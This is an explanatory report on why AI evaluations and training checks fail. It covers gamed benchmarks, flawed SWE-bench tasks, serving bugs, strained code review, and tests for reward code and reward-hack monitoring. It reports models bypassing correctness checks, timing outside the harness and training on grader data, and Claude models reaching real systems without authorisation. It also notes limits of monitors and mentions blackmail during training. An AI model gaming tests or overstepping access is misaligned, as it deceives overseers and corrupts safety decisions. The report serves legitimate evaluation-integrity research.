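Outsiders tried and failed to verify Sakana AI's claimed speed-ups. Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reproduces the company's correction, in which Sakana reported that the system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let it bypass the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologised for its "oversight", though it had already caught another form of cheating and thrown out some early results in which the system reused answers from an earlier run.

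Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, then said the real gain would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% gain means running twice as fast, so even the top of this range was far below the bottom of the original one.

The company published a revised study that September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark behind the original claims. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known loopholes. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. At that size, very few are needed. If 197 kernels run 1.49 times faster and three seem to run 100 times faster, the average is

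(197 × 1.49 + 3 × 100) / 200 ≈ 2.97

so three bad results in 200 are enough to double it. A median would hardly have moved.

Some kernels that did not exploit the harness were also wrong. KernelBench tested each kernel on random numbers but never varied the input's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues re-examined Sakana's original kernels and found that this limited testing had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. Lange and colleagues responded to such problems with a new benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs.

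### What Mythos Preview did to its tests

Anthropic uses similar tasks to judge how much a model could speed up AI research, an ability its safety policy treats as dangerous. In one test, Mythos Preview had to make training code run faster. It moved the work into a part of the program that the harness didn't time, so the harness timed almost nothing. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on it.

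Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. Its software checks every transcript for cheating and other problems, so Anthropic could exclude the affected attempts. Staff also read all the attempts that produced the top scores. The reported results, including a 52-fold speed-up of the training code, should therefore not depend on the tricks. The tricks also mattered little to the safety decision, because recent models had passed nearly all the tests' thresholds and Anthropic no longer used the tests to rule out danger.

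The timing gap presumably existed when older models took the same test. A harness can therefore be good enough for one model and fail with the next, even though nobody has changed the code.

A model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it honestly. Anthropic improved its cheating detection after releasing Opus 4.6 and found 11 problems in a web research test that the model had solved in unintended ways. When the company blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have made the score too low.

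Time limits can also hide a model's ability. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, ends each attempt after a fixed period, so a model on a slow server completes fewer steps. Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard rules. When Anthropic extended the limits to four hours and used corrected versions of some tasks, Mythos Preview scored 92.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Anthropic made both changes together, so the figures don't show how much of each gain came from extra time.

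### Two programming benchmarks that OpenAI gave up

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability for a while. Each task comes from a real bug report for an open-source program, and the harness runs tests that programmers wrote for the original fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the best 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes faults that those reviewers had missed. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details the task didn't specify. One test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct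 repair that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features the description doesn't mention.

OpenAI considers the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If all of these tasks, about 82 or 16% of the benchmark, were impossible, no model could score above 84%. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. It failed only about 30 tasks in an average run, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82.

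Some of the tasks may be more solvable than the engineers thought, or the models may have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original repairs or exact details of some tasks from memory. Anthropic tested this for Mythos Preview by removing every problem that any of the models it compared might have memorised. Mythos Preview still scored well above Opus 4.6, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at programming, but its 93.9% score may still overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar bugs.

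OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that a model had trouble passing, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept bad repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which such tests let agents pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair, and they report that 24% of the top 50 places in the public ranking were wrong as a result.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, after the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

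| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public part) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | About 82 | 200 to 249 |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% to 34% |

For SWE-Bench Pro, the lower figure comes from AI agents whose findings a researcher checked, and the higher one from experienced engineers. The engineers were more than twice as likely to say the main fault was tests that let incomplete work pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates the figure at about 30% and retracts the recommendation. It also warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are companies' arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

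### Three serving bugs that the tests missed

A harness can also work properly and give a good score to a model that users aren't getting. In August 2025 people began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three bugs to which Anthropic traced the problem, all in the software that runs its models for customers.

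| Fault | Models affected |
|---|---|
| The system sent requests to servers set up for a different context length | Sonnet 4, with 16% of requests affected in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on some servers caused errors in generating tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the step that picks out the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

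Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests but eventually reached about 30% of Claude Code users. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September.

Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the bugs. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If a model writes one wrong word but recovers and reaches the right answer, the harness records a pass, but the person reading the reply sees the mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. And because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, the complaints didn't seem to have a common cause.

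Even without those obstacles, the bugs would have been hard to see. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, the model normally passes 80% of them, and the routing error cuts that to 60% for the tasks it affects. The score falls by 0.16 percentage points if the error affects 0.8% of tasks, and by 3.2 points if it affects 16%. The difference between two ordinary runs can have a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points, so even the worst hour might not have stood out.

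Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in more places. The software engineer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ quotes, thought this was the wrong lesson and pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler bug, because a small test can compare the chosen tokens with a known correct list, whether or not the model recovers later. Such a test would be less likely to catch a routing error, which comes from how several working parts fit together.

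The evaluations missed problems again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse for some users. One was an instruction to keep replies short, which showed no harm in several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop. Another change contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an automated test that runs without a break would never have triggered it.

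### Errors that make a model look safe

The same size of error can be a nuisance or a danger, depending on its direction and on what the test measures.

| | Score falsely low | Score falsely high |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a dangerous ability | The company may release a dangerous model without enough protection | The company may restrict a harmless model |
| Test of a safeguard | The company may spend time repairing a safeguard that works | The company may rely on a safeguard that doesn't work |

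A single fault can cause both dangerous errors, making a model look less capable and better behaved than it is, without producing scores that look strange. Suppose a server problem makes 30% of calls to the model return nothing. In a test of hacking ability, an empty reply counts as a failure, so a model that can solve 50% of the tasks appears to solve 35%. In a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, an empty reply contains nothing harmful and may count as a refusal. A model that helps with 10% of such requests then appears to help with 7%.

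A poor set-up can produce falsely low scores even when the code has no defects. Anthropic set thresholds for its kernel-writing test at a 200-fold speed-up, equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work, and a 300-fold speed-up, equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model work as an agent, and 427-fold with an experimental one. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the same model from below both thresholds to above both.

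One precaution is to use the highest score that any version of the model achieves. Anthropic did this when testing Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, using versions from several points in training. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate an ability, but for dangerous abilities that is safer than understating it. For tests of a safeguard, the cautious choice would be the lowest score.

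People are probably also more likely to look for a fault when a result is inconvenient. A team that hopes to release a model next week will investigate an alarmingly high hacking score, and may find a broken grader, but it has much less reason to question a low score. Even if a harness made errors equally in both directions, the uncorrected errors would then tend to favour release. No company seems to have disclosed that it released a dangerous model because of a falsely low score, but companies are also least likely to discover this kind of error.

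### Whether haste was to blame

No account of these faults attributes them to tiredness or a deadline, and several give other causes. OSWorld's tasks broke because websites changed after its developers had finished. Programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's. Anthropic tested the instruction about short replies for weeks, so more time with the same tests would not have helped.

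Haste could still affect whether anyone finds such faults. The audits of SWE-bench Verified needed at least six engineers for each task, and Anthropic's staff had to read Mythos Preview's best attempts one at a time. A company that cuts testing time from months to days, as OpenAI reportedly did for some testers, has less time for such checks.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 connects time pressure with the reliability of tests in a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the card's warning that a misaligned model could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". Anthropic was not greatly worried because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. The essay calls this reasoning circular, since a model that had interfered with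 the tests could also have produced the reassuring result.

The objection is sound for any test that the model helped to build or repair. It is weaker for the tests that outsiders ran, including those by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Deadline pressure increases the risk, because engineers who need a broken harness working by morning have good reason to ask the model to fix it and little time to review its changes.

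## Reviewing code that AI writes

An engineer can ask a model to fix a broken test harness in a sentence or two. The remaining work is to read the result and decide whether to accept it. Much of the work at leading AI companies is now done this way. Fatigue and haste still cause errors, but at different points. A tired engineer who writes little code by hand will make few typing errors, but may leave a requirement out of the instructions or approve a change after reading half of it.

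### Forty-five times as much code

In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. A Chinese news brief on an amended version of the filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. According to TechSpot, the share of Google's code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026.

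The share of a company's code that AI writes depends on what the company counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, but probably nearer 90% of all useful code, including single-use scripts.

The volume figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Output may have grown more than fivefold in a single quarter, or the filing may give an average, which a few engineers running many AI agents could raise.

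Close reading becomes difficult with either figure. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague spent an hour reviewing them.

| Code compared with 2024 | Lines per day | Time per line with one hour of review | Time per line with eight hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 36 seconds | – |
| 8 times | 800 | 4.5 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 45 times | 4,500 | 0.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

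The 100 lines and the single hour are invented, but the ratios don't depend on them. If review hours stay fixed and reviewers read everything, each line gets a forty-fifth of the attention when there is 45 times as much code. Engineers who no longer write code have more time to review it, but even a full day of reading gives each line less than a fifth of its former time. In practice, reviewers skim tests and repetitive code and slow down for the parts that matter. That works if they can tell which parts matter, but the DeepSpeed error resulted from the position of one ordinary-looking line.

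More code also means more defects unless the number of defects per line falls proportionally. The earlier team introduced 100 defects and caught 90. With 45 times the code and the same number of defects per line, it would introduce 4,500, and catching 90% would leave 450. To let only 10 through, as before, it would have to catch 99.8%.

### Why checking wears people out

Reviewing code requires sustained attention, the ability that sleep loss harms most, and reviewers rarely find a serious defect. If one change in 50 contains one, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 98% of the time. A better model makes it harder to stay attentive, because the reviewer finds defects less often and has more reason to expect that the next change is fine.

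Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee because its operators get out of practice. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and debugging, skills reviewers rely on.

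The most widely reported measurement of the strain of working with AI comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) uses “brain fry” to mean the mental fatigue that workers described from using or supervising AI tools too much. About 14% of those who used AI had experienced it, and ITPro gives 18% for people in software engineering and development.

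Particle News reports that workers who did a lot of supervising of AI put in 14% more mental effort than those who did little, and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People with "brain fry" made 39% more major errors and 11% more minor ones. Workers felt more productive as they went from one AI tool to three, but less productive with more than three.

These are correlations from a survey, and the errors are presumably the ones workers remembered. People with harder jobs may both supervise more AI and get more tired, and people who feel foggy may be more likely to recall mistakes. The survey also covered marketing and human resources, where brain fry was more common than among programmers. It supports the claim that supervising AI is tiring but doesn't show how many defects a tired reviewer misses.

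Employers can add to the load by rewarding volume. According to the article's opening, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers. That measure rewards engineers for generating more code but not for reading it carefully.

### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A *pull request* is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before merging it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests.

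Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, but longer hours weren't the main reason for the increase in pull requests. He et al. attribute an increase of roughly 50% to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected all developers at once, which may or may not have involved AI.

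Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and the total also grew a lot, so the number of these changes rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and code beyond that was either approved with a click or left to the AI reviewer.

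Approving without comment isn't always careless, since a reviewer may read closely and find nothing to say. Review thinned for everybody's code, and reviewers didn't approve AI-written code with less scrutiny than the rest. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

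Public code shows a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI and counted human comments per thousand lines in changes that a person had reviewed. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Meanwhile, regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code (a median rise of 183%). Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over far more lines. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, because automated reviewers may now deal with the small points that people used to raise.

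### What a count of reverts misses

As output doubled, reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other drawbacks.

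Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. When an error is silent, nobody notices the problem, so nobody reverts the change. The DeepSpeed and averaging errors both lasted more than a year, so both changes would have counted as successes by a 14-day measure.

The study also ended too early to catch defects that take a long time to surface. AI's share of pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, which means much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when data collection ended. By comparison, repaired defects in Linux had lasted more than a year on average. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole, but the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were using the new tools to fix old defects or fixing mistakes the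 tools had made.

An unchanged revert rate would be weaker evidence still for a training pipeline, which has no customers to complain when it breaks.

### Whether AI writes worse code

Findings on the quality of AI-written code are mixed, and much of the research concerns how easy the code is to maintain. Among the studies that He and colleagues summarise, one found that development sped up for a while in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, but their code became more complex. Another found that code written by AI agents is rewritten more. A controlled experiment found that developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI than on code written without it.

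Direct counts of defects are scarcer. According to a speaker whose remarks Rosa Del Mar (2026) summarises, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, found about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in those written with AI as in the rest, in a sample of 470. The figure does not adjust for the number of lines in each pull request. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request had 66 lines and the median for the rest was 41, a ratio of 1.6. If CodeRabbit's sample was similar, size alone could explain most of the difference.

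In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic judged that Claude's code had been somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025 and had since become about as good, though its staff didn't all agree. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists specific problems: vulnerable code, overclaimed research results and simple mistakes that make a safety measure look less promising than it is. Mistakes of the last kind may not cause a crash, so a team could drop a good safeguard because of one and never learn that the experiment was faulty.

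### Claude as a reviewer

The same report describes how Anthropic checked code changes in April. People reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases, which held most of the nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some of the research code. A Claude model, Opus 4.6 at the time, also read proposed changes for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. Where appropriate, automatic tests then checked that certain rules still held, for example that two machines that shouldn't be able to exchange data still couldn't.

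The check for mismatches is well suited to catching some of the worst errors in this field. In 2019, a change meant only to tidy OpenAI's code reversed the reward. A reviewer that checks whether a tidy-up has changed any results has a fair chance of catching a flipped sign like this. The check would be little help with an omission, such as the dataset missing from Claude Opus 4.

Research code gets the least coverage because researchers merge it less consistently into the codebase that Claude monitors. Skipping the merge is reasonable for throwaway experiments, but a company bases its safety decisions on the results of some of them.

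Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that the company uses on nearly every pull request and also sells. Several agents search a change for bugs in parallel, try to filter out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users logging in to a service, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it. The system can't approve changes, so a person still has to.

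Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect, but that figure measures false alarms, not the bugs the system missed. An analysis in *When AI builds itself* is a better guide. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release.

Catching a third of the bugs is a good result for an extra check, since they had all got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time. But the other two thirds would still have reached users, and the analysis included only bugs that had caused a visible incident. According to Anthropic, its engineers had written the code, so the result also isn't evidence of how well Claude catches mistakes in code written by another Claude.

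### Tireless reviewers with the same blind spots

An AI reviewer works as well at four in the morning as at ten, and reads the fiftieth file as closely as the first. Reluctance to delay a colleague's release doesn't affect its reviews. If tired, hurried people are approving code without comment, an AI reviewer that reads every line is a real improvement.

An AI reviewer may misunderstand the same things as the model that wrote the code, so adding a weaker reviewer who makes different mistakes can remove more defects than running the AI reviewer again. Suppose a model introduces 100 defects, and 30 of them come from a misconception that the AI reviewer shares. The AI reviewer catches 90% of the other 70 and none of the 30, so 37 remain. A second pass by the same reviewer leaves about 31, and more passes can't get below 30. A person who catches only half of the defects of each kind would cut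 the 37 to 18 or 19.

The figure of 30 is invented, and no published study seems to have measured the overlap for training code. Some overlap seems likely, because Mythos Preview learned partly from the transcripts of older Claude models, and an older Claude model reviewed its code. Using another company's model as the reviewer might help less than expected, since all of these models learn from public code. The faulty averaging formula was in widely used libraries for years, so a model could easily have learned it as the normal way to write that line. Amazon's coding agent also found few of the silent errors just by reading the code.

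People share blind spots too, as the forum discussion of that formula showed. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has proved it adequate. This is a sensible default for systems that help to build their own successors, but nobody has proved human review adequate either, especially when reviewers spend only a second on each line.

### Asking the engineers to explain

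Anthropic's stated standard, according to O'Reilly, is that its engineers must still understand every line of code that an agent creates, "for now". It is hard to see how anyone could do that for thousands of lines a day. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described the company as being at a stage that Bodkin and colleagues summarize as people managing by exception only.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the standard directly with a comprehension audit. Independent experts would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it at short notice, without letting them use AI to work out their answers. Somebody on the team would need to know how the code behaves and why the team built it that way, but nobody would have to explain the inner workings of the model. If the team failed, any release that depended on the work would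 be delayed.

Random sampling would keep the number of audits manageable. If teams couldn't explain a quarter of their work, the chance that 17 audits would find at least one failure is

1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 99%

At a failure rate of 5%, reaching the same confidence takes 90 audits, so auditors would need other clues about where to look, such as large changes that people approved without comment.

No company has tried these audits, and they would lose some of the speed that AI provides, because a team that has to understand its code can't accept code faster than it can learn it. They might also lead engineers to ask for smaller and simpler changes, which are easier to review. But an audit tests whether people can explain their code, and people can explain code that is wrong. The forum user who defended averaging the gradients argued for it clearly and might well have passed an audit.

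## Checks before and during a training run

An audit can show whether engineers understand their code, but finding out whether the code is right requires running it on a case with a known answer. A program can repeat that check at any hour, and the result doesn't depend on how tired the code's author was. But people still choose the test cases, and every check misses some kinds of error.

### Answers with a known order

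The simplest check of reward code is to score a few answers whose order nobody would dispute. For nanochat's problem about Frankie's pets, where the correct total is 19, a programmer might write:

```
good = reward("So the total is 19")
assert good > reward("So the total is 190")
assert good > reward("17, 18, 19, 20, 21")
assert good > reward("")
```

Each `assert` line stops the program if its comparison is false. The first two comparisons fail if the reward code accepts "19" anywhere in an answer, and all three fail if the reward has the wrong sign. The checks take a few minutes to write and almost no time to run.

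The test should use the number that reaches the optimiser. In OpenAI's 2019 accident, the reward model apparently ranked texts correctly and the reversal came later, so a test of the reward model alone would have passed.

A reward with a KL penalty needs two tests, one for the sign of the score and one for the sign of the penalty. At the start of training, the model is identical to its starting version, so the penalty is zero and better text should get a higher total. To test the penalty, the programmer keeps the text and its score the same but doubles the probability that the model assigns to the text. With a score of 1 and a β of 0.5, the total should fall from 1 to 1 − 0.5 × log 2 ≈ 0.65. If the penalty has the wrong sign, the total rises to 1.35.

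A reward model has no exact right answers to test against, but labelled pairs work almost as well. Suppose a good reward model agrees with the labellers on 70% of pairs. On 50 new pairs, it should agree about 35 times and a reversed model about 15 times, so random variation would rarely make one look like the other. This test wouldn't catch a small set of reversed labels like those in UltraFeedback, because if 3% of the labels were reversed, 50 pairs would include only one or two.

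Tests also fail to catch their author's own misunderstandings. A programmer who believed the faulty averaging formula was correct would have written down 2.5 as the expected loss, and the test would have passed. Wen and colleagues therefore compare training code only with references that the code didn't produce. They also check some of their tests by adding a fault to a copy of the input and confirming that the test catches it. A programmer can do the same for reward code by reversing the sign on purpose.

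### A short trial run

A short trial run tests every step from the reward to the weights. In the earlier example with four texts, the average reward at the start is 0.57, so the advantage is +0.43 for cheerful text and −3.57 for explicit text. Cheerful text should therefore become more common within the first few adjustments. If it becomes rarer, something has reversed the reward. With 400 samples before and 400 after, a rise from 60% to 70% would be clear, because it is about three times the standard error.

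Engineers have to measure how the model changes during training without using the reward code. If that code is faulty and also produces the reward graph, the graph can rise while the model gets worse. The test questions should also be new, because training with random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on an old mathematics test.

Trial runs that check only for stability are poor at finding silent errors. Wen and colleagues ran 100 steps on each of three kinds of text, and checked whether the run followed its recipe and trained stably. Their whole-run checks were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of those 21 was silent. To catch silent errors, a trial run needs to test a specific prediction that could prove wrong, such as the right starting loss or a rise in cheerful text. Even then, 100 steps can't reveal a fault that builds up slowly or begins late in training.

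### Reading what the reward code receives

Reward code can rank answers correctly and still receive text it shouldn't, as it did when Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally exposed their models' reasoning. Redwood Research proposes that someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code or reward model receives. If a share p of episodes is faulty, the chance that n samples include at least one of them is

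1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the 8% of episodes that Anthropic first reported for Claude Mythos Preview, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%.

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 0.2% | 18% | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 30,000 |

At a minute per sample, reading 100 samples takes less than two hours, and reading 30,000 takes about three months of full-time work. Reading is therefore a good way to find common faults, but finding rare ones requires a program. The last column shows how much evidence a company needs before it can call a fault rare. To confirm with 95% confidence that exposure is below 0.1%, the target Webull reported for Anthropic, a company would have to check about 3,000 random samples and find no exposure in any of them.

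A tired reader can still catch a common fault. If a fault affected 8% of samples and the reader overlooked three out of four faulty ones, reading 100 samples would reveal it about 87% of the time. But the reader has to know what to look for. Redwood Research assumes in its estimate that somebody has clearly told the reader to look for exposed reasoning.

The formula assumes that each sample is an independent random draw from all the episodes. Somebody in a hurry might instead take ten episodes from each of ten environments. If the fault affects every episode in 8% of environments, those 100 samples are no more likely to reveal it than ten independent draws, and the chance of finding it drops to 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

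Clustering can also make faulty episodes easier to find, if people know where to look. The smaller error in Claude Opus 4.6 mostly affected samples near the end of training, and Redwood Research suggests concentrating some of the reading on such influential parts of a run. If all the faulty episodes in the table's last row fell within the final 1% of training, they would make up 1% of the episodes there, and 100 samples from that period would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

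Redwood also points out that a company may have no representative sample of its environments until it has trained a full model. In that case, reading samples may reveal the fault only in time to protect the next model.

### Changing only the reasoning

Reading samples shows whether the reward code receives the model's reasoning. Redwood Research suggests a perturbation test to find out whether the reasoning affects the score. Developers change only the reasoning in a finished episode, run the reward code again and compare the two scores. A program can do this for a large random set of episodes.

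For a grader that always gives the same score to the same input, such as nanochat's, a single changed score would prove that the reasoning matters. A language model used as a grader may score the same episode differently each time, so the test has to separate the effect of the reasoning from this ordinary variation. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of σ and the change in reasoning shifts the average score by d, an 80% chance of detecting the shift takes about

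n = 16 × (σ/d)²

episodes. Suppose σ is one point on a ten-point scale. A shift of half a point takes 64 episodes, but a shift of a hundredth of a point takes 160,000. Redwood Research considers an effect as small as that plausible, in a scenario where access to the reasoning moves 1% of scores by one point.

More deliberate edits can make the test much more sensitive. Redwood describes a scenario in which a grader penalises only remarks about gaining power, which are rare. Random changes to the reasoning would almost never touch such a remark. If the tester instead adds one to every episode, the penalty appears every time, and a few dozen episodes may be enough to show it.

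The test can't detect an effect that no edit triggers, and it doesn't measure the indirect effects of training on how openly a model reasons. It mostly requires computing power to rerun the graders. For an episode where the model operated a computer, the team may also need a saved copy of that computer's final state.

### What Anthropic checks before training

Before training, Anthropic checks its RL environments for mismatched instructions and ways to cheat, but it hasn't measured what share of these faults it catches. It says it trained Mythos Preview on some faulty environments that the checks missed. It learned this from the model's concerning behavior during training.

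A separate evaluation checked for environments that could teach a model to seek power. Each environment was scored on whether its task encouraged goals in the outside world, well beyond the task itself, and on whether gaining resources or influence would help the model earn a high reward. No environment scored highly on both, and staff who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. This is useful evidence about the design of the tasks but not about their code.

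Errors in the configuration around an environment can matter as much as errors in its reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in another company's evaluation environment let them reach the internet. A small program can check for this kind of fault by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment and stopping the run if it succeeds. The check would miss any route that the program's author hadn't thought of.

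### Monitoring episodes during training

Anthropic also monitors episodes during reinforcement learning to catch problems that the first evaluation missed. It uses the same tools to filter the example answers it trains on.

Anthropic tested a key component of the system on a set of realistic reward hacks, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly. For about 90% of the hacks, the component detected the problem often enough that Anthropic would have treated it as severe. It also reliably detected several published datasets known to cause wider misbehaviour in models trained on them. Anthropic concluded that the monitoring gives a strong but imperfect view of such problems.

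The 90% figure refers to kinds of hack rather than individual episodes, and the rates for the two can differ widely. A monitor that flags only one cheating episode in 20 will raise about 50 flags if the model cheats 1,000 times, enough for an engineer to investigate, but it will probably miss every episode if the model cheats only five times. The figure also covers only hacks that someone at Anthropic had thought to test, and a new model may find others.

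Monitoring works best for frequent hacks. During OpenAI's training of a model on programming tasks, the model discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all the training environments. Each hack produced a large spike in the monitoring results, but someone checking one environment at a time might have mistaken such a shared fault for normal behavior.

Monitoring takes engineers' time as well as computing, because they have to respond to problems without teaching the model to evade the monitor. Anthropic therefore keeps its monitors out of training. When it finds a problem, it builds a small separate test that reproduces it, tries out repairs on that test, and retrains the model on different material. Developing the repairs for one problem, in which models resorted to blackmail, took several months. A team close to a release date would be tempted to skip some of those steps.

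thezvi quotes a plan by Anthropic to extend the monitoring to its own development work. The company would keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with its published principles. thezvi doubts that Anthropic is close to completing this and similar plans.

### Rules that a healthy run obeys

A forgotten `zero_grad()` would pass all of these checks, but TrainCheck would detect it. Jiang and colleagues presented this tool at the OSDI computing conference in 2025. It checks for violations of *training invariants*, rules that should hold throughout a run. For example, `zero_grad()` must clear any nonzero gradients, and `optimizer.step()` must change the weights.

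TrainCheck infers these rules automatically. It first runs example programs that are probably correct, such as official tutorials, and records their function calls and the changes to the model and optimiser. It then generates candidate rules from general templates, such as "these two values always match" or "this call always causes that change", and keeps the ones that fit the recordings.

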